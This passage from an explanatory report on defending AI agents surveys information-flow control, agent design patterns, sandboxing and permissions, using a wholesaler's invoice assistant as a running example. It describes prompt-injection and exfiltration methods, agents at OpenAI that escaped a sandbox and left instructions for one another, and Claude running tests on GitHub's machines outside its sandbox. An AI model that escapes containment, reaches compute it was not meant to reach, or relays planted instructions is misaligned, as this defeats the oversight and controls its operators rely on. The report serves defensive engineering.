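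The policy sets limits *U* and *S* for each argument *a* of a tool, and the software allows a call only if *u*(*a*) ≤ *U* and *s*(*a*) ≤ *S* for every argument. The payee can read a payment's reference line, so the wholesaler sets *S* = 0 for that argument. If a planted instruction gets the quarantined model to append a customer's address to the invoice number, the result has *s* = max(0, 1) = 1, and the software rejects the draft regardless of how the attacker worded the instruction.

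The same rule can block legitimate work. If a model reads twenty messages to find one invoice number, the number carries the labels of all twenty, so a single private message makes it private too. Similarly, the interpreter looked up the account number under a name from the email, so strictly *u*(account) = 1, and a policy with *U* = 0 would refuse every payment. The firm has to declare the number trusted again once it comes from a supplier record. Specialists call this endorsement, and each endorsement is a human judgement in an otherwise mechanical system.

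The strictest goal of information-flow control is noninterference. For confidentiality, it requires that if two runs differ only in private data, an outside observer sees exactly the same thing in both. Labels on values don't fully achieve this, because a program's actions also reveal information. If a plan drafts a payment only when no complaint about the supplier is on file, a supplier that receives nothing can guess that somebody complained. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the CaMeL paper demonstrates two such side channels against CaMeL itself, one through an indirect dependency like this one and the other through an error that the attacker provokes.

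*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach in FIDES, a planner that tracks confidentiality and integrity labels, enforces policies deterministically and can selectively hide information from the model.

### Six patterns and what each forbids

CaMeL is one of the more elaborate members of the family. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with present language models. They ask instead which limited agents can, and start from one principle: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six ways to approach this:

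| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Trigger an action on the list, by controlling the request |
| Plan-then-execute | Tool results can't change which tools run | Alter the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | One document can't affect how the assistant treats another, because a separate model reads each and returns a restricted answer | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
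| Dual model | The model with tools can't read untrusted text, and the model that reads it can't use tools | Corrupt the values that the quarantined model returns |
| Code-then-execute | Untrusted data can't rewrite the program that the model wrote beforehand | Alter the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The user's prompt can't influence later steps, because the software removes it from the context | Influence the step that the prompt was needed for |

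CaMeL follows the code-then-execute pattern. The map-reduce pattern is simpler and suits the wholesaler's mail sorting, where Meta's Rule of Two would have required someone to approve every move. A separate model can read each message and return one of three words: order, invoice or complaint. Ordinary software then moves the message. A hostile message can end up in the wrong folder but can't affect any other message, so the firm can reasonably skip the approvals.

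A fixed plan is only as safe as the tools in it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that tidies a user's files and commits in advance to a search command and a move command. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The wholesaler's draft tool is safer because it takes few arguments and the banking software checks them.

### Agents that instruct other agents

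The guarantee can disappear when a firm connects protected assistants. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2: an orchestrator that divided the work, one that queried a database, and one that sent notifications. They asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside address as well.

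The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans. But the orchestrator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instruction. The notification agent's privileged model read the planted sentence and wrote a plan that included an extra email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next. They also prove that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, every such hierarchy of two or more agents has this weakness if any of its tools returns untrusted data.

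Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. They tested it on a benchmark derived from AgentDojo, a standard set of office-style tasks with planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is not very reassuring, because it averages over many kinds of attack, and an attacker who knows the system would target the boundary between agents. If the wholesaler later adds an assistant that answers suppliers' emails and lets the mailbox assistant give it tasks, it can't assume the combination is safe just because each assistant is safe on its own.

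### The cost in unfinished work

According to Narisetty and colleagues' summary of the CaMeL paper, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No injection succeeded within the paper's threat model.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, got a much worse result for CaMeL. They compared several designs on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, including their own design, AuthGraph. With GPT-4o as the model, the attack success rates and the shares of tasks completed without an attack were:

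| Design | AgentDojo: attacks | AgentDojo: tasks | AgentDyn: attacks | AgentDyn: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40% | 79% | 39% | 53% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 2% | 76% | 2% | 7% |
| DRIFT | 2% | 70% | 1% | 30% |
| AuthGraph | 1% | 76% | 2% | 51% |

Progent checks each tool call against rules about tools and their arguments, and DRIFT checks calls against an expected sequence and a list of permitted values. In one comparison, CaMeL took about nine times as long per task as an undefended agent, and AuthGraph took about twice as long.

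The gap between 77% and 53% probably has more to do with the model than with the fact that Wang and colleagues were testing rivals of their own system. The CaMeL paper used o3, a reasoning model, which is likely to write better programs than GPT-4o. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who tried five models, also found that the loss of utility from multi-CaMeL tended to shrink as models became more capable and was modest for the strongest. A better model helps less if the task can't be planned in advance, which is probably why CaMeL scored zero on AgentDyn.

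*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) adds a small test on newly generated cases. Attacks succeeded in 17.5% of cases without a defence and in 2.5% with CaMeL, but CaMeL's utility was only 27.5%. PromptArmor, a filter that offers no guarantee, let through 7.5% of attacks and kept utility at 90%. All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a set of forty cases, so CaMeL's 2.5% may be a single successful attack.

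These designs limit an assistant less when its job is narrower, so none of these averages predicts how much usefulness the wholesaler's assistant would lose. The wholesaler's invoices go through the same few steps every time, so a developer could write the plan once, test it and leave out the privileged model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise expect an email assistant with a fixed plan to lose little usefulness in most uses, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote.

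AuthGraph has better figures but a weaker guarantee. A planner given only the user's request and the list of tools specifies which tools the task needs and where each sensitive argument may come from. Another model reconstructs what the assistant did, and a checker compares that with the plan. In Wang and colleagues' example, a hotel listing contains a planted flight code. The checker blocks the booking because flight codes may come only from the flight search. The assistant still reads everything, so it can adapt to what it finds.

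AuthGraph's results are promising, but they don't amount to a guarantee by construction. The checker relies on a language model to decide whether an unexpected tool call is a legitimate extra step, and to answer some questions about where a value came from. When Wang and colleagues removed the check on tool names, which depends on the model's judgement of extra steps, attack success on AgentDojo rose from 1% to 21%. For tasks that need replanning midway, the planner also reads untrusted content, although it can then choose only from a list of tools approved in advance. An attacker who can fool one model might also fool the checker's model or the planner. AuthGraph also excludes attacks that poison the source an argument should come from, so it would accept the $1,900 invoice.

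### Attackers who know the defence

Many guardrails did well against fixed sets of attacks and then failed against attackers who adapted to them. Narisetty and colleagues warn that almost all tests of designs that enforce rules outside the model have also used fixed sets. They compare seven such designs on paper, including CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, but test only Progent against adaptive attacks.

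Progent was a sensible target because it has a soft spot. Ordinary software checks each tool call, but a language model writes the rules and can widen them as the task proceeds, partly on the basis of what the tools return. The researchers designed a message that presented the malicious action as a routine, pre-approved step, hoping that the rule-writing model would permit it. The assistant and the rule-writer both ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The test used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, combined with every planted instruction for that setting, and the researchers ran it three times. The average attack success rates were:

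| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent held up, but the test was mild. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite disguise made the assistant itself less likely to follow the instruction, so the low figure may partly reflect a weak attack. They did not test attacks that use only tools the rules already allow. The workspace tasks could not show whether the defences worked, because the small model did not follow the planted instructions there even when undefended. The means without those tasks are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

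In banking, the setting closest to the wholesaler, the adaptive attack nearly doubled the attack success rate. The rise was 1.8 percentage points, which is larger than either standard deviation (0.7 and 1.3), although Narisetty and colleagues dismiss it as within one. With three runs, it may still be noise. Progent also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% and needed about fifteen times as many model calls. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company that develops similar security tools, and they call the results preliminary and not peer-reviewed.

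Progent's central assumption, that a model can write the rules safely, therefore held in the test, but the test barely challenged it. CaMeL doesn't need a model to write rules at run time, because people write its policies as code. An attacker who adapts to CaMeL would look for side channels, values the policy has to let through, or a user willing to paste something.

The assumptions that the user's input is trustworthy and that someone has labelled every source correctly look weaker, even without an experiment. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled content as trusted. A developer who forgets a label on a new tool therefore opens a security hole without causing any visible failure.

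### Adoption in products

Information-flow control has reached commercial software, at least as a component for developers. On 20 May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that FIDES gives each piece of content one label for integrity and another for confidentiality, and that the labels follow the content through tool calls. Microsoft adds that most agents in production still rely on a defensive system prompt or a hand-made list of permitted actions.

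Microsoft's article *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* presents prototypes built on GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding assistant, and other systems. In one scenario, a stranger files a problem report in a public software project and asks the assistant to add information from a private project as a comment. With labels in place, the private text would keep its private label in the comment, and a policy could stop the assistant from posting it publicly.

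A toolkit feature protects a product only after someone switches it on, labels the sources and writes the policy. A small firm that buys a finished agent should ask the vendor whether software outside the model decides where an account number may come from, because a vendor could also say "protected against prompt injection" about a product that only has a filter.

### What a proof covers

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) proves results about such designs in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a proof. He rejects noninterference as too strict, because a calendar assistant that tells anyone who requests a meeting when its owner is free reveals private data on purpose and would fail. He instead compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and the same outside checks but never obeys untrusted content. The real agent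 is relatively secure if it lets an attacker tell apart only private values that the attacker could also tell apart by sending some input to the reference agent.

His main theorem concerns a fence, a rule that withdraws tools. If, by the first untrusted read, the software has permanently withdrawn every tool that an injection could call, then every plan is relatively secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of the agent's messages. The theorem assumes that each injection makes a single tool call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. A fence that comes after the email leaves a gap, even if the plan hasn't yet read the secret it is about to use, because the agent's memory may already hold other secrets.

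The wholesaler can't use this fence as it stands, because the assistant has to draft payments after it reads the invoice. Checking the fence against the definition wouldn't reveal this problem, because the reference agent loses the same tool. Dongol notes that software that denies every call is trivially secure in this sense, so a firm has to test separately whether the work gets done.

His results on approvals are more useful to the firm. In one of his examples, a user approves a reply, and the approval permits the next outgoing message, whatever its content. An injected message can then go out first, carrying private data and using up the approval. This attack fails if the approval covers only the exact content, although an observer who can time the messages may still learn whether a private value equals the approved text. The bookkeeper's approval should therefore apply to one draft with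 a particular payee, amount and reference line, and lapse if any of them changes.

The proofs concern leaks. Dongol excludes actions that do harm without leaking anything, so his theorems don't cover a payment to the wrong account. Preventing that harm requires a different property, such as control-flow integrity together with a policy on where account numbers come from, and someone has to think of that policy and write it. Without a rule that every invoice the assistant opens must end in a draft or a message to the bookkeeper, an assistant can also silently drop invoices and still satisfy the policy. CaMeL's own policies check one tool call at a time, so they can't easily require that something eventually happens, but Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole plan before it runs and could enforce such a rule.

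A proof also applies to a model of the software, so it holds for the running system only if the two match. Dongol lists seven conditions, including that the language model can reach tools only through the checking software, that a refused call has no effect an attacker can see, and that outsiders can't write to trusted sources. A calendar that accepts strangers' invitations fails the last condition, and the wholesaler's supplier records may fail it too, since staff often edit them at a supplier's request. If a fraudster persuades staff by phone to change a supplier's bank details, the interpreter will correctly label the new account number as coming from the supplier records, and the policy will allow the payment.

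## Engineering experience with sandboxes

Dongol's proofs assume that the language model can reach its tools only through the software that checks them. On a real machine, engineers have to enforce that restriction, usually with a sandbox. They have learned about sandboxes mostly by building them, attacking them and publishing some of what went wrong.

The wholesaler's mailbox assistant hardly needs a sandbox at first, because it has a few fixed tools and can't run programs. If the firm then wants it to compare the month's payments with the bank statement, the easiest way is to let the model write and run a short script. But a script can do anything the user account running it can do, which on the bookkeeper's computer may include reading saved passwords and contacting any server. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, by NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks systems to test them, treats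 the ability to run arbitrary code as the highest-impact risk in an agent that others can reach.

### From process rules to virtual machines

Every program depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, use the network and start other programs. A sandbox either limits what the kernel will do for the assistant's programs or runs them on a different kernel.

A filter in the assistant's own software is weaker than a sandbox. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that such a filter can inspect a command before it starts but can't monitor or control what the command sets off. Willison (2026) describes an attack on an agent from the data company Snowflake. The agent had a list of commands it could run without asking. A planted instruction hid a harmful command inside a listed one, and the agent ran both.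 Snowflake has since fixed the flaw.

Four techniques are common. The ratings come from Anthropic's documentation for developers:

| Technique | What separates the assistant's programs from the host | Isolation | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process rules | The host's kernel refuses certain actions, such as writing outside one folder | Good | Very low |
| Container | The programs see their own files and processes but use the host's kernel | Depends on the set-up | Low |
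| gVisor | A substitute kernel, itself an ordinary program, handles the programs' requests | Excellent if set up correctly | Medium to high |
| Virtual machine | The programs have a complete kernel of their own on simulated hardware | Excellent if set up correctly | High |

Process rules are built into ordinary computers. According to AI Engineer's account of a 2025 talk, OpenAI's Codex command-line tool uses them on macOS and Linux. On macOS the rules start by denying everything, and the developer then allows the operations the work needs.

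Containers are popular because they start quickly and most developers know them. Docker, which makes the best-known container software, argues that letting containers share the host's kernel was fine while developers ran code they had written and reviewed themselves. An agent writes new code during each job, and that code may run without anyone reading it first. If it exploits a flaw in the shared kernel, it can take over the host.

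Anthropic gives gVisor and virtual machines the same rating, but NVIDIA considers gVisor's guarantees different from those of virtual machines and potentially weaker. NVIDIA is also less worried about the slowdown from virtual machines, since starting one often takes little time compared with waiting for the language model. A few extra seconds wouldn't matter for the wholesaler's monthly reconciliation.

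A virtual machine can still fail against a capable attacker. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes the security company Trail of Bits on a test in which a model specialised in cyber attacks often broke out of an off-the-shelf virtual machine. Even a simulated display gave the model more to attack. One of Schneier's readers quotes another passage about Firecracker, a virtual machine with very few features. There the agent froze the whole computer but did not escape, though the tester thought it might have with more time. Firecracker therefore protected confidentiality better than availability. An office assistant that misreads an invoice is far less dangerous than a specialised model trying to escape, but the test suggests that the right sandbox depends on the model inside it, so a firm that upgrades the model should check the sandbox again.

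### Files, network, credentials and settings

Strong isolation doesn't protect a password that the assistant can read inside the sandbox and send out. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open scheme for scoring sandboxes, describes the most common set-up as a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, and calls it "a false sense of security".

NVIDIA's red team considers three controls mandatory:

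1. **Block network access except to known destinations.** Otherwise an attacker who hijacks the assistant can copy data out or open a direct connection into the machine. The restriction should extend to the servers that look up internet addresses, because a look-up can itself carry data.
2. **Block writing outside the workspace**, the folder for the current job. Computers run some files automatically, for example when a user opens a command window. If the assistant can write to such a file today, an attacker's code may run tomorrow, outside the sandbox.
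3. **Block writing to configuration files everywhere**, including in the workspace. These files can make the agent software run a command whenever a certain event occurs, often outside the sandbox, and can change the assistant's standing instructions for every later session. NVIDIA wants users to edit them by hand, with no button for approving an edit by the assistant.

It recommends six more:

| Recommended control | Reason |
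|---|---|
| Block reading outside the workspace | An attacker can't explore the machine or find secrets there |
| Sandbox the whole programming environment, not only its command line | Extensions and start-up scripts often run outside the sandbox |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | A flaw in a shared kernel exposes the host |
| Ask the user again for every exception | One legitimate approval could otherwise cover a later attack |
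| Supply only the secrets that the current task needs | A hijacked assistant can't use the others |
| Delete and rebuild the sandbox regularly | Old ones accumulate secrets, private code and software that an attacker can use |

NVIDIA arranges the permissions in tiers. The company first bans access to its most sensitive files, and no user can override the ban. The assistant can read and write freely inside the workspace, except for configuration files. A short list allows specific exceptions the work requires, and everything else needs the user's approval each time. This keeps approval requests rare enough that people might still read them.

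Over six months, NVIDIA's red team tested agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. Where a company had restricted outgoing connections properly, the testers had to do everything through the agent, which slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable. They still obtained credentials by gradually persuading agents to display them in the chat. NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents it tested or how often each control stopped the testers, so its ranking of controls rests on their judgement.

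The chat leaks show why secrets should be kept out of the assistant's reach. Willison describes a method from the software company Deno in which programs in the sandbox see a meaningless placeholder instead of the real key. All outgoing traffic passes through a program called a proxy, which replaces the placeholder with the key when a request goes to an approved server, so a stolen placeholder is useless to an attacker.

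The assistant can still use the key through the proxy, however. If the wholesaler's bank issues one key for both drafting and releasing payments, hiding the key doesn't stop a hijacked assistant from releasing a payment, so the firm needs a key that only works for drafts.

These controls also suit organisations that don't sell AI. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes layered protections for an assistant that reads security reports from outsiders, much as the wholesaler's assistant reads invoices. The protections are meant to handle cases where the assistant opens a password file to be helpful, a report contains planted text, or the assistant inherits secrets from the user's session.

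Many firms don't have such limits in place. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, by the security vendor Sophos, warns that most agent products have sandboxing switched off by default. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, notes that several of the controls it recommends are still only planned even at the leading AI laboratories, and it lists restrictions on outgoing traffic among one laboratory's goals.

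### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026 Anthropic described how it contains its model Claude in three products. Each runs code in a different place:

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Chat, with some code and file creation | Programming | General office work |
| Boundary | Temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Process rules on the developer's machine | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
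| Blast radius, according to Anthropic | The container | The local workspace | The folder that the user shares |
| Cost | Starting a container | Little delay | Starting a full virtual machine |
| Reliance on the user's skill | None | Must understand shell commands | None |

Each claude.ai session gets a fresh file system, which disappears when the session ends. Claude can't reach the user's own files or continue in the same workspace another day. That makes a failure less harmful but also limits the work Claude can do. Before the launch, Anthropic's engineers mostly did conventional security work to protect the company's servers and isolate customers from one another.

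Claude Code needs access to the developer's files, command line and network to be useful. Anthropic first let it read freely but required the user's approval before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Users soon paid less attention to the approval requests, so Anthropic added process-level rules that allow reading, restrict writing to the workspace and block the network by default. Claude rarely has to ask for approval within those limits.

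Anthropic's table lists the local workspace as the blast radius, which is accurate only for changes the assistant makes. The rules let the assistant read more widely, so it may see secrets elsewhere on the machine, and the network block has to keep them from leaving. If the developer opens the network for one task, those secrets are also at risk.

Cowork is for people who can't judge whether a shell command is safe, such as the wholesaler's bookkeeper. Anthropic therefore wanted a boundary that is always on and doesn't depend on the user's decisions about individual commands. The virtual machine can access the folder the user chose but no other files on the computer, and the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine. The folder can be read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. The bookkeeper could share the invoices as read-only and give the assistant a separate folder for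 its reports.

The bookkeeper still has some role in keeping the sandbox secure. Sharing the whole documents folder greatly increases the damage the assistant could do, and each connector to an outside service increases it further. Cowork replaces many small technical decisions with a few that an office worker can understand. This is a real improvement, but those decisions still require some care.

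Cowork's design also shows a conflict between security and resilience. At first, the software that runs the assistant's loop was inside the virtual machine too, so no process outside could grant it an exception. But when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all. Anthropic moved the loop outside and kept running code inside, so Claude can now explain an error and help fix it. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still limits the code's access to files and the network. It also moved locally installed tools outside, partly because they were hard to audit in the virtual machine, so administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

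### What went wrong

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that had the same cause. When a developer opened a project folder, Claude Code read the project's settings before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Those settings could include commands, so in the most direct case an attacker's command ran before the developer had answered. Claude Code now waits for the answer before reading the settings.

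NVIDIA's ban on writing configuration files wouldn't have helped, because the files came with the folder and the assistant didn't write them. NVIDIA acknowledges this gap and lists malicious start-up commands among the dangers that remain after its mandatory controls are applied. A wholesaler that downloads a folder of invoice templates from a supplier should treat the settings in it as untrusted.

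Another failure involved Cowork's list of approved internet destinations, which had to include Anthropic's own service for the product to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the shared folder could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the files through because the destination was on the list.

Anthropic concluded that approving a domain grants the assistant every function the domain offers, including, in this case, uploads to other people's accounts. Its fix is a proxy that passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the credential issued for that session. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because the server can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. Code that gained full control of the virtual machine could therefore presumably bypass the proxy.

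Other products have had similar problems. Willison describes an attack on ChatGPT accounts in which the attackers needed to load code from a domain that the page's security rules allowed. YouTube was one of the few domains allowed, and one of its functions could return text of the attacker's choosing as code. OpenAI fixed the flaw. In another case, which involved no attacker, Willison asked Claude to test some virtual-machine software that couldn't run in Claude's sandbox. Claude ran the tests on GitHub's computers instead, which Willison found creative. It could do this because its access to a GitHub project also let it use GitHub's automation service, which runs on computers outside the sandbox.

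At the wholesaler, a list of approved domains would include the banking software but would not show that data could leave through the reference line. The firm also has to list what the assistant can do at each domain.

A different failure came to light when companies asked why their security software couldn't monitor Claude in Cowork. Many firms install endpoint detection, software that watches each computer for signs of an attack. The virtual machine that contained Claude also blocked this software from monitoring activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators collect activity logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A firm that relies on quick detection may therefore prefer weaker isolation that lets its security software monitor Claude, or pay for separate monitoring inside a more strongly isolated environment.

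The February 2026 exercise, in which the prepared prompt succeeded in 24 of 25 runs, supports the opposite conclusion. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would also have followed the user's instruction, and concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by keeping the credentials file out of reach or blocking the transfer. Warning the employee or using a classifier that flags any transfer of credentials might have helped in this case, but either could fail on the next attempt. Restricting access to the file is more dependable than blocking the transfer, because a network block works only if none of the approved destinations accepts uploads for someone else, as the Cowork case shows.

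In Anthropic's experience, widely used components such as gVisor and the software that runs virtual machines held up, while its own additions failed. It therefore advises developers to be wary of custom parts. That advice makes sense, but the Trail of Bits test showed that established components also have flaws. Developers also can't avoid custom parts altogether, because every firm has its own list of destinations and its own rules about who may see which file.

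These accounts are unusually candid, and they explain the mechanisms well enough for other developers to check their own products. But they are self-reports, and Anthropic chose what to include. It discloses failures in Claude Code and Cowork but none in claude.ai's container. It doesn't give the number of sessions or attacks, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from the three start-up flaws. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens makes a similar point about the laboratories' reports on test agents that broke into other companies' systems. He finds the reports commendable and plausible but hard for outsiders to verify. He understands why a company might keep the details of its sandbox private, though more people looking at them would find more flaws.

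Reports of success need the same caution. *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, from the security vendor CrowdStrike, states that none of the company's attacking agents has escaped its sandbox so far. The strength of that evidence depends on the number and difficulty of the attempts. A sandbox that fails in one run out of ten would still have about a 4% chance of getting through thirty independent runs without an escape.

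### Instructions that travel between sandboxes

Firms usually sandbox each assistant separately. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argues that this may not be enough when many assistants share a channel, though he says he is mostly assessing other people's arguments. His main example comes from OpenAI's test agents in 2026. He explains that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for each other in a shared store of software packages, and that these changed what the recipients did. Personal assistants could pass instructions to each other in the same way through email, Slack or shared documents.

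Green sees this as the two halves of a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from system to system. One half is text that hijacks an assistant, and the other is an assistant that passes the text on. The worm can spread without breaking any sandbox, because each assistant reads and writes only where its owner allows.

Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) adds that such a text could stay in an email archive and take effect again whenever an assistant summarises old messages. Deleting and rebuilding the sandbox, as NVIDIA recommends, wouldn't remove it from the mailbox. Anthropic came close to this problem by accident when its staff discussed the prompt from the February exercise on Slack. Somebody pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the researchers added a marker to the text to detect whether an agent picked it up.

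Whether a worm spreads depends on how many other assistants a hijacked one can reach. If it sends the text to *k* of them, and each is hijacked with probability *q*, then it hijacks an average of

*R* = *k* × *q*

others. With *k* = 50 and *q* = 1%, *R* is 0.5, so each generation is on average half the size of the last and the worm dies out. With *q* = 3%, *R* is 1.5 and the worm grows, at least until it runs out of new targets. A rate of 3% might look tolerable to a firm that considers only its own assistant.

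Docker's *17,600 Actions* responds to Green by proposing to restrict the shared channels too. Docker recommends separating the right to read from the right to write, controlling every place where an agent can leave lasting data, and limiting each credential to the operation at hand. It also recommends that companies track activity across agents, since thousands of actions can each look reasonable while the work as a whole drifts from the task. Docker sells sandboxes, but the proposal is sound for something like a package store, because agents need to read packages from it and few need to add any.

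The argument is weaker for email, because email is meant to let strangers write to the firm. But the firm can still restrict what its assistant writes. The wholesaler's assistant can't send mail, so it can receive a worm but not forward it by email. A supplier's assistant might read the reference line on a bank statement, but that line has only eight digits, too few to hold instructions. If the firm later lets its assistant answer suppliers by email, *k* rises from zero to the number of suppliers whose assistants read their mail.

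The evidence for a worm is still limited. Green reports that OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on self-copying instructions, but he knows of no case outside a laboratory. The agents he describes were also highly capable models being tested in an environment that some experts consider poorly built. Willison quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believes that a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped in the same way with suitable software. If Ptacek is right, the breakout is partly evidence about bad sandboxes, but Green's argument would also apply to good ones.

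### Grading a sandbox

"Sandboxed" can mean anything from a read-only folder to a virtual machine without a network. Willison complains that vendors rarely document their sandboxes well enough for him to judge how far to trust them. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* tries to make the word more precise by splitting a sandbox into seven layers. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, which sets out the full rules, scores each layer's strength from 0 to 4:

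- 0: no restriction
- 1: a restriction that the assistant's programs can ignore or get around
- 2: enforcement by separate software, which an operator can reconfigure
- 3: enforcement by the kernel, which nobody can loosen during the session
- 4: the thing to protect doesn't exist inside the sandbox

A separate score from 0 to 3 measures how finely an operator can adjust the restriction. The scheme also recommends combining products and taking the higher score at each layer. One of its examples combines E2B, a service that runs agents' code in Firecracker virtual machines, with Warden, a tool that applies policies to agents:

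| Layer | E2B | Warden | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from the host | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Limits on memory, processor and disk | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Files | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Network | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Credentials | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Control of actions | – | 2 | 2 |
| Logging | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The table shows that E2B has the strongest possible isolation, but programs inside the sandbox can read the secrets. A single overall grade would hide this weakness.

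However, taking the maximum is optimistic because it assumes that combining the products creates no new gaps. Anthropic's experience suggests that failures occur in the software that joins established parts. The products' coverage can also differ, for example if traffic takes a route that only one of them controls.

The scheme's test for data theft has a similar weakness. According to TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the scheme counts a sandbox as addressing this threat if its file, network and credential layers each score at least 2. Cowork would probably have passed before Anthropic fixed the upload problem, because the virtual machine had its own file system, the user's credentials stayed outside it and a proxy enforced the list of allowed destinations. The difference would have appeared in the score for fine control, where a list of addresses earns 2 and rules that inspect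 the content of requests earn 3, so a firm worried about leaks has reason to look for a 3 on that measure.

The scheme gives no points for human approval, because the sandbox doesn't provide it. The bookkeeper's check of each draft therefore adds nothing to the wholesaler's grade. That is reasonable for comparing products, but a firm can't read its total risk from the table.

Most of the scores also lack independent tests. The project had graded 26 products, but the chief executive of the software company Coder notes in TechRadar that nearly all the grades come from documentation. Under the scoring rules, such grades are preliminary. When he tried to grade the sandbox that OpenAI's agents had escaped, he couldn't score several layers, because OpenAI had described the separation from the host only as "highly isolated" and hadn't mentioned resource limits or files. He gave the network layer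 about a 2, and the agents had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in that layer's proxy, so a layer with that score can still fail.

He also identifies two omissions in the scheme. It doesn't cover what happens after an escape, such as whether the operator can stop the assistant and replace its credentials automatically. It also scores the quality of logs but not how quickly a person learns of something unusual, so a product could score well even if its owner only notices a theft days later.

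The project includes a program that checks a running sandbox against its claimed scores. A firm without the staff for that, such as the wholesaler, could run a simpler test. It could put a fake password file on the bookkeeper's computer, ask the assistant for a script that reads the file and sends it to an address the firm controls, and see which of those steps, if any, the sandbox blocks. If the fake password arrives, the sandbox isn't ready for real passwords. If it doesn't, the obvious route is closed, but the firm still has to check each approved destination.

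## Usage data on permissions and human approval

A sandbox limits which files and servers an assistant can reach. The account the assistant uses determines what it may do there. In the Cowork case, Claude had to reach Anthropic's service, but nobody meant it to upload files to a stranger's account there. The wholesaler's mailbox assistant has to reach the banking software, where the same connection could draft a payment, release one or download three years of statements. The firm can decide in advance which of these actions to allow, or it can have a person approve each action. Anthropic's usage data raise doubts about relying on case-by-case approval, though they are weaker evidence than they first appear.

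### What a permission specifies

Permissions first have to distinguish reading data from changing it. Anthropic notes that a firm can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live data. Permission to make changes often needs to be divided further. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, would let an agent that sorts support tickets read the whole queue but change only routing and labels. For an agent that changes a company's computer systems, he would require separate permissions to propose a change and to apply it. The wholesaler likewise separates drafting a payment from releasing it.

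A permission can also limit the details of an action, such as the amount or recipient. Traditional access tokens, the digital passes that programs show to online services, often grant access only to broad categories such as "payments". NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, points to a newer standard, Rich Authorization Requests, which allows much narrower permissions. A bank that supported it could issue a token for one draft to one supplier. At other banks, the wholesaler needs a setting in the banking software to enforce that limit.

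Under default denial, the firm lists what the assistant may do and the software blocks everything else, because nobody can foresee every harmful action. NIST warns that agents with broad access may use unexpected tools or data and cause damage such as deleting entire datasets. If the wholesaler banned only the release of payments, the ban would not cover a "schedule payment" function that the bank adds next year.

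A permission table for the mailbox assistant might look like this:

| Action | Rule | Limit | Where the firm enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
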